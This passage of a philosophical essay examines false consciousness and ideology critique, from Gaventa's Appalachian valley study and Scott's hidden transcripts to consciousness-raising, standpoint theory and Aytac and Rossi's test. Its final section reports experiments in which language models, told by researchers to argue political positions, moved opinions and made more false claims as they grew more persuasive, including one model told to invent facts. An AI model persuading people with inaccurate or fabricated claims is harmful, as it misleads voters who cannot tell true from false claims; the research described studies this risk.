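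### Private dissent

The most damaging criticism of Gaventa's account came from the anthropologist and political scientist James C. Scott. He had lived among poor rice farmers in Malaysia, who were polite to rich landowners in public and cursed them at home. Scott called what subordinate people say out of their superiors' hearing a "hidden transcript". In an article on everyday resistance, he also argued that quiet tactics such as foot-dragging and false compliance made up much of subordinate people's politics. If he was right, a researcher who finds no protest may have seen only the public performance.

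In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguished two versions of false consciousness. In the thick version, which amounts to consent, subordinate people believe in the values that justify their position, so a tenant thinks his landlord deserves the land. In the thin version, which amounts only to resignation, they believe only that the order is natural and inevitable, so the tenant thinks the landlord will keep the land whatever anyone does. Scott rejected the thick version and had serious doubts about the thin one. In a passage that Gaventa quotes, he wrote that historians should ask why subordinate groups have so often overestimated their own power and the chances of emancipation.

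Gaventa's own material supports Scott against the thick version of false consciousness. In his 1973 article he reported that a resident might point to a mountain from the porch of a company-owned house and say, "They stole it from my daddy." People who talk like this do not believe the company deserves its land. They had held a grievance for two generations without taking it to court or to the ballot box. This was closer to what Kuran calls preference falsification than to false consciousness. Gaventa has accepted that his question about quiescence risked underestimating resistance, and he calls Scott's criticism one of the most useful his book received.

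The thin version holds up better, since a man can believe that the company stole the mountain and also believe that nobody will ever get it back. Scott's question about overconfident rebels doesn't settle the matter, because people who rebel leave more traces than people who give up. Private talk also may not show what people really think. Scott told The Conversation that hidden transcripts exist at every layer of a group, and that ordinary politeness can misrepresent what we think. A miner drinking with his friends has an audience too, and may curse the company more fiercely than he would alone.

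Scott also gave a reason to doubt that people who rebel must have held false beliefs before. In a passage quoted by the Center for a Stateless Society, he argued that the people at the base of revolutionary movements usually seek goals well within their understanding of the ruling ideology. The valley fits this pattern. When residents complained about the Association's taxes, they were asking officials to enforce the existing law, which they could do without giving up a belief in private property. Their protest shows that they minded about the taxes, but it is little evidence of whether a false picture of society had held them back before.

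### Who supplies the false beliefs, and who wants them

Rosen doubts the explanation that false beliefs exist because they keep a society stable. Such an explanation needs a mechanism. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them survive, since natural selection connects the benefit to the result. Rosen finds no comparable mechanism that would make a society produce the beliefs it needs. He also notices an inconsistency in Marxist accounts, which say that rulers form ideas that suit their own interests but that the ruled passively take in ideas that do not suit theirs.

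He offers a simpler explanation of why people comply. Several hostages could overpower a lone gunman if they moved together, but none can be sure that the others will follow. So they obey him, though they neither accept his authority nor misunderstand their own interests. The valley's tenants seem to have been in much the same position. A tenant who complained alone could lose his house within days, but the Association could hardly have evicted everyone who mined the coal that earned its royalties.

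Gaventa can explain how consent was manipulated more easily than most theorists of ideology can, because he can name the company and describe its methods. But those methods explain why people obeyed better than they explain what people believed. The threat of eviction gives a man a reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't give him a reason to think the eviction is just.

Wilson (2021), in *Why They Know Not What They Do*, takes up Rosen's problem and argues that a theory of false consciousness must also explain why some people in the same position escape it. This suggests comparing tenants with neighbours who owned their homes in a place like Clear Fork. If the tenants stayed quieter, fear would be the likelier cause, since both groups had heard the same things about the company. Wilson's own case is the British women who campaigned against votes for women. One of them, a wage-labourer named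 Maud Simkins, shows how easily an observer can mistake a reason for a delusion. She believed that women were domestic by nature, but she also argued that political responsibility would be a third burden on women who already had a job and a household. That argument reflected an accurate understanding of how tired working women were, even if she was wrong about the vote.

In *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, Kogelmann (2024) asks why oppressed people would choose their rulers' outlook when better ones are available. He thinks the usual answer, that rulers own the newspapers, churches and schools, is incomplete. If many workers wanted to read criticism of the rich, a rich publisher could make money by printing it, and some publishers would put profit before class interest. He also argues that propaganda mostly strengthens what people already think. In parts of Germany with no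 history of anti-Semitism, for instance, better reception of Nazi radio was associated with fewer deportations of Jews.

Kogelmann concludes that control over the supply of ideas works only if there is some demand for them. Oppressed people might want to believe their society is fair because the belief protects their self-respect, or because it helps them work hard and do as well as they can within it. They then look for evidence that supports the belief and avoid evidence that doesn't. Kogelmann recognises that this has limits, since people cannot easily believe they are treated as equals when the law forbids them to vote or own property.

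His argument about publishers does not fit Middlesboro in the boom years. The Association had controlling interests in the town's banks, railroads and industry, so an editor who attacked it would have had trouble finding advertisers. By the 1960s outside news reached the valley, so control of the press can't explain much of the silence after that. The argument about demand is more plausible. A miner might well have preferred to think that hard work would be enough to support his family. But this belief is unlikely to have survived the loss of three-quarters of the county's mining jobs. And mud from the strip mines had ruined Lowe's small plot, regardless of what he preferred to think.

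Kogelmann also argues that if believing in the system helps people to live with it, a critic who persuades only a few of them may harm them. Those few are as poor as before and can no longer think there is a good reason for it. They benefit only if enough others change their minds for the system to fall, and Kogelmann admits that he does not know how a critic should weigh this risk. In the valley, the people who listened to the researchers got some land, but they had risked eviction, while the researchers could go home.

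### Lukes's defence and what the valley supports

Lukes had by then softened his position. In the second edition of his book (2005), he accepted that people have many interests, which may conflict, and that what counts as a "real" one depends partly on what the analyst is trying to explain. He also gave "false consciousness" a more modest meaning, the power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation and presenting as natural what could be different. He denied that the term gives the analyst privileged access to the truth.

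Lukes's essay *In Defense of "False Consciousness"* (2011) defends the idea against people who think there is no truth for anyone to be misled about. Bernard Harcourt wrote a comment on it, whose abstract appears in *Looking For Like-ness* (2011). He says Lukes treats false consciousness as incompatible with Michel Foucault's notion of "truth regimes", the ways in which each society settles what counts as true, but he thinks the two ideas have more in common than Lukes allows. Lukes still seems right that false consciousness requires a truth to be misled about, since anyone who says that a company misled its tenants must think that some of what the tenants believed was false.

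This answers a sceptic about truth, but it only partly answers Polsby. In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter separates mistakes about what is good for us in itself from mistakes about what will help us to get it. A scholar can often prove the second kind. She could use the county's records to show a resident that he was wrong to think the Association paid its share of tax, but not that he was wrong to prefer a quiet life to a fight with his landlord. Under Lukes's own rule of 1974, the resident decides questions like that.

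The evidence from the valley best supports the claim that silence was not agreement. People could lose their homes for complaining, and when some of them had help and less to lose, they did complain. This is enough to discount their acquiescence as evidence of consent. The evidence that the Association had stopped grievances from forming is much weaker, since families had kept telling each other how it took their land. On the whole, the case fits Lukes's second kind of power, in which people have a complaint and nowhere to take it, better than his third, in which power keeps them from forming one. Some residents may also have been resigned, as Scott's thin version of false consciousness describes, but resignation is hard to distinguish from a realistic view of the odds.

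This verdict should not be extended to the valley's later politics. Kogelmann cites Lukes's 2011 essay as an attempt to use false consciousness to explain why poor working-class people vote Republican. In 2016 Donald Trump won about 80 per cent of the vote in the four counties that the valley crosses, which were once mostly Democratic. Gaventa argues that presidential results may hide the local campaigns under way at the same time against mining companies and absentee owners, and Gaventa (2019) recommends attention to such activism as a more emancipatory view of rural politics. He does not say that anyone manipulated the valley's Trump voters. *Power and Just Transitions* (Gaventa and Schwartzman 2026) follows the valley's struggles through the decline of coal.

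People who vote for Trump may indeed also fight a strip mine, but the word "emancipatory" expresses a preference about which of their actions deserves attention. Many more people voted than joined a campaign. The reasons for discounting the valley's earlier silence do not apply to these votes. By 2016 people in the valley voted by secret ballot, could hear both candidates attacked every day, and no longer depended on coal companies for most of their jobs. A scholar would need new evidence about how they came to their choice in order to discount it.

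## Consciousness-raising and the verdict of the people concerned

Gaventa was an outsider who had to infer what the valley's residents would have said under freer conditions. In the late 1960s, women in the United States began meeting in small groups to answer the same kind of question about themselves, a practice they called consciousness-raising. This seems to answer the charge of elitism, since people who discover together that others have misled them about their own lives don't need a party or scholar to tell them so, although the women in these groups were always a tiny fraction of the women they spoke about.

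### What the groups did

Many early members were young, white and college-educated, and had worked in the civil rights movement or on the student left. New York Radical Women, one of the first groups, began in 1967. One of its members, Kathie Sarachild, presented a programme for consciousness-raising to other activists in 1968. About a dozen women met regularly in someone's home, without men. They chose a question, such as who did the housework, and each woman answered from her own life. Then they compared answers and asked who gained from the pattern. Some people on the left dismissed this as therapy. Carol Hanisch replied in "The Personal Is Political" (1970) that the problems women described had collective solutions, not personal ones.

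Black women often found that neither these groups nor the civil rights movement had words for their situation. The philosopher Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, describes the Combahee River Collective, whose members began meeting in 1974. They discovered that people had treated all of them as ugly because they were clever, and they coined the term "smart-ugly" to describe this. Before hearing the others, each of them could have blamed the experience on her own looks.

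The best-known discovery of this kind concerned sexual harassment at work. In 1975 women at Cornell University, in New York State, took up the case of Carmita Wood, an office worker who had resigned because of a professor's sexual advances. The state had refused her unemployment benefit on the grounds that she had left for personal reasons. Lin Farley, who taught a class there on women and work, had already heard her students describe losing or leaving jobs in similar circumstances. Susan Brownmiller recounts in her memoir *In Our Time* (1999) that the women planned a public meeting and needed a name for what they were protesting. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before settling on "sexual harassment".

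Comparing stories gave these women evidence that none of them had alone. A woman who thinks she must have encouraged her boss, or that he is an unusually bad man, has less reason to think so once most of the other women in the room describe the same thing. But the stories were poor evidence of how common the problem was, because women who had them were the most likely to come. A 1976 survey by the magazine *Redbook* had the same flaw. About nine in ten of the 9,000 women who replied reported harassment. When the federal government surveyed a random sample of its own employees in 1980, 42 per cent of the women reported some form of it in the previous two years. That is less than half the magazine's figure, but still far too many to explain as individual bad luck.

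A sceptic could say, with some justice, that the groups taught women to see ordinary flirtation as an injury, since a new word does change what people notice. But the women could check the word against what had happened to them, and nobody in the group could sack them for their answer. In that respect the groups ran a small version of the counterfactual test. They removed the influence of bosses and husbands, but replaced it with the members' influence on one another. Jo Freeman, herself a feminist organiser, warned in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay of the early 1970s, that groups without formal leaders tend to acquire informal ones. Circles of friends end up making the decisions, and the other members have no way to remove them because they were never elected.

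### When a group has earned its conclusion

Haslanger notes that Sarachild and others defined consciousness-raising by its results, not by a fixed procedure. The risk is that this definition can become a test of what participants conclude. If a group of women talks for a year and concludes that their marriages are fine, someone can say that their consciousness has not yet been raised. Haslanger also counts consciousness-raising as successful only if it yields a warranted criticism, but she tries to explain what makes a criticism warranted.

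A woman starts with a "gut refusal", the feeling that she will not put up with something. By itself, this may be only a whine. A child who doesn't want to go to bed has given her parents no reason to change her bedtime. To turn the refusal into a complaint, the woman takes it to others in the same social position. They ask whether the trouble lies in her, in one badly behaved man, or in how people generally treat women like her. They meet where the people they are complaining about cannot correct them, try to guard against their own biases, and invent words where they lack them. Then they form a hypothesis about what causes the harm, test it against whatever research they can find, and revise it. They tell others that a practice is unjust only after they have done this.

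A group that has done all this has what philosophers call a pro tanto claim, meaning that its complaint must be considered but other claims may outweigh it. Haslanger would have democratic politics decide how to respond, whereas the vanguard treated its knowledge of a class's interests as giving it the right to rule. She draws on the political theorist Danielle Allen, who argues that even just decisions require some citizens to give things up for others, and that the injustice lies in making the same group do so every time.

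One of her examples shows this on a small scale. In 2019, girls at a Maryland high school learned that boys had rated their looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention, and forty girls went to the main office to say this was not enough. The school then held a two-and-a-half-hour discussion, in which several girls described earlier abuse and harassment. The boy responsible for the list said afterwards that things needed to change. The girls had made the people they accused listen and reply, though they had not taken over the school's discipline.

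Haslanger's account is less reassuring about members of the group who did not take part in the consciousness-raising. She says that some members of a subordinate group may not support the claim made on the group's behalf, and that this does not show the claim to be misguided. She is right about injustice, since a practice can harm people who don't mind it, but it does not follow that the group wants the practice changed. In the 1970s American feminists campaigned in the name of women for an Equal Rights Amendment to the constitution, and Phyllis Schlafly organised thousands of women against it. The deadline for ratification passed in 1982 with the amendment three states short. Each side could argue that its position was good for women, but could not truthfully say that women as a whole had asked for it.

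### The same test in the wrong hands

Haslanger herself raises the most obvious objection, which is that neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination also meet, compare grievances, coin words and come away with a new worldview. For example, twenty parents might each have a child who developed autism soon after a vaccination. Each might think it a coincidence until hearing the others, just as each of the women at Cornell had thought her trouble was personal. The parents would then have a gut refusal, a shared experience, a sense that doctors dismiss them, and a hypothesis about the cause.

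Her answer is that the hypothesis must survive testing, and that nobody need honour a demand based on claims that the evidence refutes. This handles the parents' case well. Their group contains only families in which a vaccination and a diagnosis came close together, so they cannot learn from it how often children become autistic without the vaccine. A Danish study published in 2019 followed more than 650,000 children and found no more autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who had not. The women at Cornell had a skewed sample too, but when researchers later surveyed a random sample, they found that harassment was common. Evidence from outside the groups therefore distinguishes the two cases, which neither the members' sincerity nor the quality of their discussion would have done.

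A drawback of this answer is that it gives someone outside the group a say in whether the group's conclusion stands. Haslanger wants the group to draw on "critical social science", meaning research that looks for the causes of suffering in institutions. A group could choose researchers who already share its outlook. But if it accepts only mainstream research, it may miss harms that nobody has defined yet, as any survey would have missed sexual harassment before the term was defined. Haslanger admits that evidence may not be able to refute some claims by misguided groups, and that her argument is seriously incomplete without criteria for objectivity. Some of what neo-Nazis say about Jews is plainly false, but their belief that a nation should value its own "race" above others is not a factual hypothesis, so rejecting it takes a moral argument. Even if their group passed every empirical test,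 it would have only a claim for others to weigh, and that limit protects everyone else better than the tests do.

### Only participants

The idea that people must reach this kind of verdict themselves is much older than the women's movement. Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces it through abolitionists such as Frederick Douglass and through the rules Marx drafted in 1864 for the International Workingmen's Association, which began from the premise that the working classes must win their own emancipation. The theory of false consciousness was meant to explain why the oppressed, if they can free themselves, have not done so. Roberts thinks the usual version of the theory is worthless. But he also thinks earlier critics refuted it to little effect, because they gave people who believe in self-emancipation no other account of what stands in the way, and so people kept returning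 to the theory.

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, tried to keep the theory without putting a party in command. His model in the 1960s was psychoanalysis. An analyst may suggest that a patient resents his brother, but on Habermas's account the suggestion is confirmed only when the patient recognises it in his own history. In the introduction he later wrote for *Theory and Practice*, Habermas separated three tasks that Lukács had given to the party. Scholars test a theory by scientific argument, groups of people apply it to their own lives, and those who will bear the risks decide, by agreement among themselves, whether to fight. Whoever brings the theory unavoidably claims at first to know better, but Habermas called this superiority fictitious and in need of correction, since in a process of enlightenment there can be only participants.

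Raymond Geuss gave the idea its clearest form in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). As he reconstructs it, a critical theorist argues to a particular group that they hold a certain belief only because they have not been free to examine it, and that the belief frustrates them by their own standards. The theory must be factually accurate, like any other, but it is confirmed only if the people it addresses would freely accept it once they had the freedom and knowledge they now lack. By this rule, a theorist who calls workers deluded is wrong about them if they hear her out under free conditions and still disagree.

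This seems to be the best safeguard in the tradition, but the phrase "free conditions" is its weak point. A theorist can say that anyone who rejects her theory is not free yet, just as a psychoanalyst can treat a patient's denial as resistance. Like Gaventa, she has to set her terms beforehand, and she has to describe the conditions without mentioning the answer she hopes for. She could require that nobody present can dismiss or evict the people concerned and that they have seen the company's tax records, but not that they have overcome bourgeois thinking.

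Haslanger rejects part of Geuss's rule. She separates whether a criticism is justified from whether it enlightens anyone, because people believe things for many reasons besides good evidence. That is sensible, since otherwise a stubborn audience could refute a sound theory. But it removes the veto that the rule gave to the people concerned, leaving them protected only by her insistence that the critic's claim is pro tanto. She also discusses Robin Celikates, who thinks critics should mainly remove whatever stops people from questioning their situation and leave the questioning to them. Celikates is closer to Habermas, and the role he gives the critic is harder to abuse. Haslanger objects that the critic need not be an outsider, and that people who have raised their own consciousness can say outright that a practice is wrong.

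Maeve Cooke takes the worry further in *Re-Presenting the Good Society* (2006). She accuses theories of "epistemic authoritarianism" when they give a select few privileged access to the truth about society. She also objects to calling something valid for people regardless of their own reasoning. Cooke keeps the idea that a whole society can be wrong, but she wants everyone who says so, including the critic, to defend the claim in open argument where anyone may answer. A consciousness-raising group meets this demand when it argues its case in public, but not if it treats other women's disagreement as a symptom.

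### Who has a standpoint?

Feminist philosophers have been debating a version of Cooke's problem in their work on standpoint theory, which holds that marginalised people can come to understand some parts of society better than others do. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, illustrates the theory with a case from the philosopher Briana Toole. Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, knows that a college building has no automatic door button on the floor where she has class. Janie, who walks, thinks the building is fine. Elsabeth knows about the missing button simply from getting around. On the classical view, she would achieve a standpoint only by working out with others why the college built it that way and why nobody had asked her.

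Theorists call this the achievement thesis. Its appeal is that being a woman or a worker does not by itself make anyone right. Theorists disagree about how far outsiders can achieve the standpoint. Some hold that a man who does the work can achieve a feminist standpoint, and others that there are firm limits on what he can learn. On either view, most members of the marginalised group may lack the standpoint named after them. Milanovich quotes Alison Jaggar's 1983 remark that nobody finds the standpoint of women by surveying women's beliefs under male dominance. Lukács had said nearly the same of workers.

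Liam Kofi Bright thinks this lets an educated minority decide in advance what the marginalised believe. In practice, he says, achieving a standpoint means coming to agree with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, Bright (2024) proposes that, under conditions often found in real oppression, others should defer to the group's majority view on questions that matter to it. The majority view is the one that would win a hypothetical vote among all those affected. On this account, a leader resembles a good union representative, who finds out what the members think and argues for it even if she would have voted the other way.

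Bright supports this with a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that people vote on a question with one right answer, that each has the same chance of being right, and that they decide independently. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With a chance of 55 per cent each, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. But if the chance is 45 per cent, the majority in the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. Widespread manipulation could push the average voter's chance of being right below one half and make voters' errors depend on a common source. So the theorem supports the majority only if one already knows that nobody has misled most of its members on the question, which is what is in dispute whenever someone calls approval manipulated.

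Milanovich also objects that Bright must endorse whatever most of the group believes, including beliefs that keep the group down. One example Milanovich cites, from Amia Srinivasan, is a woman in rural India whose husband beats her and who has come to think this normal after talking with her community. The example is awkward for both sides, because a majority vote in her village might confirm the belief, but she acquired it through conversation with people in her own position, which was supposed to correct such beliefs.

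Milanovich replies to the charge of dogmatism that an achieved standpoint stays open to revision, and that it has failed if it does not fit the experience of the group's members. This is a reasonable ideal, but Milanovich concedes that theorists agree on no single method of achieving a standpoint, and that the standards of the local community largely decide what counts. Bright could fairly ask who belongs to that community. According to Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), Táíwò similarly objects that the custom of "passing the mic" to marginalised people gives disproportionate power to the elite members of their groups, since the people able to take the microphone are often those who already had access to the discussion.

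Much of the disagreement disappears if the two sides are answering different questions. Bright's vote would show what a group thinks, while the analysis that Milanovich defends helps to explain why they think it and to judge whether they are right. Presenting the conclusions of that analysis as what the group thinks would repeat the impersonation that Berlin described.

### A belief that power produces

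Haslanger faults an ideology mainly for the injustice it supports, and Rossi rejects this kind of approach. In *Ideology Critique without Morality*, Aytac and Rossi (2023) try to criticise ideology without relying on the critic's moral judgement. They point out that movements have hierarchies too. Better-off members may take over an anti-racist movement and lead it to neglect class. Liberal and radical feminists each think themselves the more emancipatory. A theorist who takes moral guidance from movements therefore has to ignore such disputes or pick a side. They also pose a dilemma. If ordinary people already know the basic moral truths, the critic need only remove what stops them from applying those truths. If she must also supply the moral conclusion, she can't trust them very much.

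By their own test, a belief is defective if hierarchical power explains why it is widespread and its persistence helps preserve the social order that relies on that power. Both conditions must hold. They compare such a belief to a referee's report that an author has written on her own manuscript. The manuscript may be excellent, but an editor who relied on the report would be reckless. Psychologists have found that people readily accept evidence that suits their own group. Both the weak and the strong do this, but the strong can spread the resulting beliefs and shield them from challenge.

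Their version of Rossi's "father knows best" example concerns the belief that "father has everyone's best interests at heart", in a society where fathers have authority over their wives and children. An investigator begins by asking why so many people hold this belief. If they have seen their fathers go hungry so that the children could eat, their belief is based on what they saw, power does not explain it, and the test is over. But if the belief is common among people from strict households and rare among people whose parents shared decisions, even when the fathers behaved equally well, that would suggest that fathers instilled it.

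She then asks whether the belief keeps fathers in charge. If wives and children obey only because the father owns the house and would turn them out, his authority would survive without the belief, much as the coal company's did in Clear Fork. The test would then not apply, even if the belief were false. If they obey largely because they trust him, both conditions hold. Fathers benefit from this trust, so they are likely to judge their own conduct generously, and nobody at home can easily contradict them. Aytac and Rossi conclude that such a belief cannot justify fathers' authority and that people have some reason to withdraw support from that authority until someone offers a better defence. As with any process test, the belief may still be true, and Aytac and Rossi do not tell anyone what to do about fathers.

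Aytac and Rossi's real-world example is what scholars of the Middle East and North Africa call neopatriarchy, in which modern states keep family laws that bind women to male relatives, and rulers present themselves as fathers of the nation. Rulers uphold the patriarchal family by law and then draw legitimacy from the values it teaches. Aytac and Rossi cite an analysis of Turkish President Erdoğan's speeches, which finds that he casts protesters as unruly women and youngsters. This evidence is suggestive, but speeches show how a leader wants people to see him, not why they support him. A Turkish voter might like the paternal talk but vote based on the economy. Aytac and Rossi accept that people may have other reasons to support such an order, so their finding would discount one argument for Erdoğan's rule but not the votes cast for him.

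### Suspicion and proof

Sleat (2025), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, argues that the test proves less than it is meant to. An interest in believing something does not always bias the person who has it, so finding such an interest is grounds for suspicion, but the belief may still be warranted. Every hierarchy also rests on ideas that favour whoever is at the top, since ideas that favoured someone else would justify a different order. The test therefore seems to condemn the ideology of every hierarchy. Aytac and Rossi partly accept this. They write that their test may well condemn the beliefs behind many states, corporations and families, and they regard this as an advantage. They add that any society needs some hierarchy to pass on its norms and that only the excess is suspect, but they don't claim to know where the line lies. Without that line, a critic can use the test to condemn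 almost any popular institution.

Sleat also argues that accusing people of motivated reasoning implies that their conclusion is false. We say that a parent is deceiving himself about his son's drug-taking because the evidence shows that the son takes drugs. But with a political judgement, such as the view that protesters are unruly, there is no agreed way to show what the believer overlooked. Sleat seems to go too far in tying the accusation to a false conclusion. An author's report on her own manuscript is worthless as evidence even if it is entirely true, and the same can hold of a father's report on himself. But Sleat is right that someone who says power has distorted a belief should point to the distortion, and that an interest is not enough to prove it.

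In a footnote he asks how anyone is to identify the dominant group. Some white men believe that "culture war warriors" oppress them, and the people they accuse believe the reverse. Whoever settles this decides whose beliefs are tested. The household is an easy case, because the father visibly controls the money and the rules. In national politics, one party may hold the government while its opponents run the universities and newspapers, so the test's result will depend on which hierarchy the investigator picks.

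Aytac and Rossi remove some of the elitism. Their critic cannot discount a belief just because she finds it repugnant, and her evidence is something other people can check, such as family law or differences between households. She makes no claim about what people really want. But she still has the authority to say why they think what they think, and most people cannot easily dispute such a finding about themselves. For example, if a woman says that she trusts her father because he is kind, the critic will reply that people raised as she was tend to say so.

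It is fair to apply the test to the critic as well. Buchanan and Levinson (2024), in *Theories of Ideology*, discuss the worry that if ideology is everywhere, it has shaped its critics too. Scholars hold positions of some authority, they teach that scholars can detect beliefs produced by power, and their standing partly depends on people accepting this. Aytac and Rossi defend experts in general on the grounds that patients can compare doctors' results with those of faith healers, and that most of science is not about the authority of scientists. Neither point helps the ideology critic much, because she has no cures to show and her subject is whose judgement people should trust.

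The investigator could reduce the problem by giving her evidence to the people whose belief she has traced, and Aytac and Rossi say they want to equip people with these tools. Suppose a daughter from one of the strict households now lives on her own wages. She reads the comparison with other families, discusses it with women who grew up as she did, and still thinks her father had everyone's best interests at heart, because she remembers what he gave up for them. Under Geuss's rule, her answer counts against the theory. Aytac and Rossi could also accept it, since she now has a reason that does not depend on his authority. But their two conditions do not require an investigator to ask the daughter, and an investigator who suspected that the father had shaped her memories too could keep the original verdict.

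## Experiments on how far people are moved and how far observers overestimate it

We can't observe how the same daughter would have turned out without her father's influence, but researchers can measure the effect of a political message by assigning people at random to that message or a neutral one. The average difference between the groups afterwards is the effect of the message, give or take chance. Several teams have recently run such experiments with conversational AI. Their results give numerical answers to the counterfactual test, but measuring how far people moved doesn't show that someone manipulated them.

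### How far conversations with AI moved people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, is the largest of these studies. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue, and the conversations covered 707 issues. In the average condition, opinion moved by 9.4 points relative to people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points.

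The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which worked 27 per cent better than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which reports American experiments, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So if the government in the detention-law example changed minds, tailoring the letters, which sounds like the most sinister part, may have contributed least. The findings on conversation differ. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from letting people interact with the AI, but in the British experiments a conversation with GPT-4.5 was about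 50 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

People move less when the question is whom to vote for. In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the candidate the AI argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. When the same team tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points. This may be because most Americans had held a view of Trump for years, while probably few had thought much about psychedelics.

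*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled people. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments, three about British policy and one about giving to charity. In the first two, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points on average compared with a chat about a non-political topic, while ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, four of them world champions, did worse than AI even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters, its advantage over them disappeared.

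These effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 study, researchers went back to 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### More claims, and more false ones

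Claims tended to be less accurate when the AI systems were more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second AI system check more than 466,000 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The second system rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

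The evidence suggests that the models made false claims because they ran out of good facts when pressed for more, and that the falsehoods were not what won people over. David Rand, a co-author of both the Science and the Nature papers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The British team tested this by telling one model to make things up. Its claims became slightly less accurate, and it persuaded people no better than before.

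That is only mildly reassuring, because people could not tell which claims were false. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

### A paid chat and an election

A campaign that wanted to reproduce these effects would have to get people to talk to its AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by paying participants about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most voters would stop much sooner, if they started at all. The participants in the Nature study were also volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, as an expert told Science Media Centre Spain. They may have been more willing than most people to hear the AI out.

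These experiments also had no one arguing the other side. In an election, campaigns answer each other, and friends, newspapers and habit also influence voters. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. AI will probably be more persuasive than advertising to the people it reaches, but the experiments were not designed to show how many people it would reach, how often, or how close to polling day.

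The number of people a campaign reached doesn't show that it had an effect either. During the 2016 American election, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans, and perhaps 32 million users could have seen their posts. Many commentators treated such figures as a measure of influence. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) examined the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans whom a polling firm had surveyed in April and October 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The study found no measurable difference in how attitudes or votes changed between people who saw more of the posts and people who saw fewer.

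That study covered Twitter but not Facebook, did not deal with the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, and did not randomly assign who saw the posts. With a sample of that size, it could also have missed a very small effect. But it shows why the number of views cannot be used to measure how many people changed their minds. The finding should not reassure anyone about long conversations with a capable AI, which are very different from posts that people scroll past.

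### Persuasion that is not manipulation

Suppose a hundred people learn that the detention law has no expiry date, and ten of them turn against it. Another hundred hear a false report that the police have already detained thousands of innocent people, and ten of them also turn against the law. An experimenter who records only opinions before and after would find the same 10-point effect in both groups, even though the first ten changed their minds for a good reason and the second ten were misled.

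Researchers have shown that conversations with a language model can lead people to give up conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that they can also lead people to believe them. The size of a change in belief doesn't indicate whether people gave up a conspiracy theory or adopted one.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* concludes that the models' power comes less from psychological manipulation than from piling up fact-based claims. This fits the data, but piling up claims may also bypass people's judgement. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and replied in under a second. Even if every claim were true, the listener might have no chance to think of an objection. However, psychologists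 generally expect opinions adopted without much thought to fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', which counts somewhat against the idea that it simply overwhelmed people.

To separate manipulation from persuasion, an experimenter would need to compare more than a persuaded group with an unpersuaded one. She could assign people at random to four groups:

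1. One group has no political conversation.
2. A second talks to an AI that makes only claims someone has checked, and that states the main objections fairly.
3. A third talks to an AI that may say whatever works, with the same number of claims and the same time to read them.
4. A fourth talks to the unrestricted AI too, but first learns who is behind it and what they want.

Afterwards she would tell the third and fourth groups which claims were false and what the AI had left out, then ask them the question again, both then and some months later. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the dishonest methods added to honest argument, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much of the effect depended on hiding the purpose. The answers to the repeated question would show how many people kept their new opinion after learning how they had come to it.

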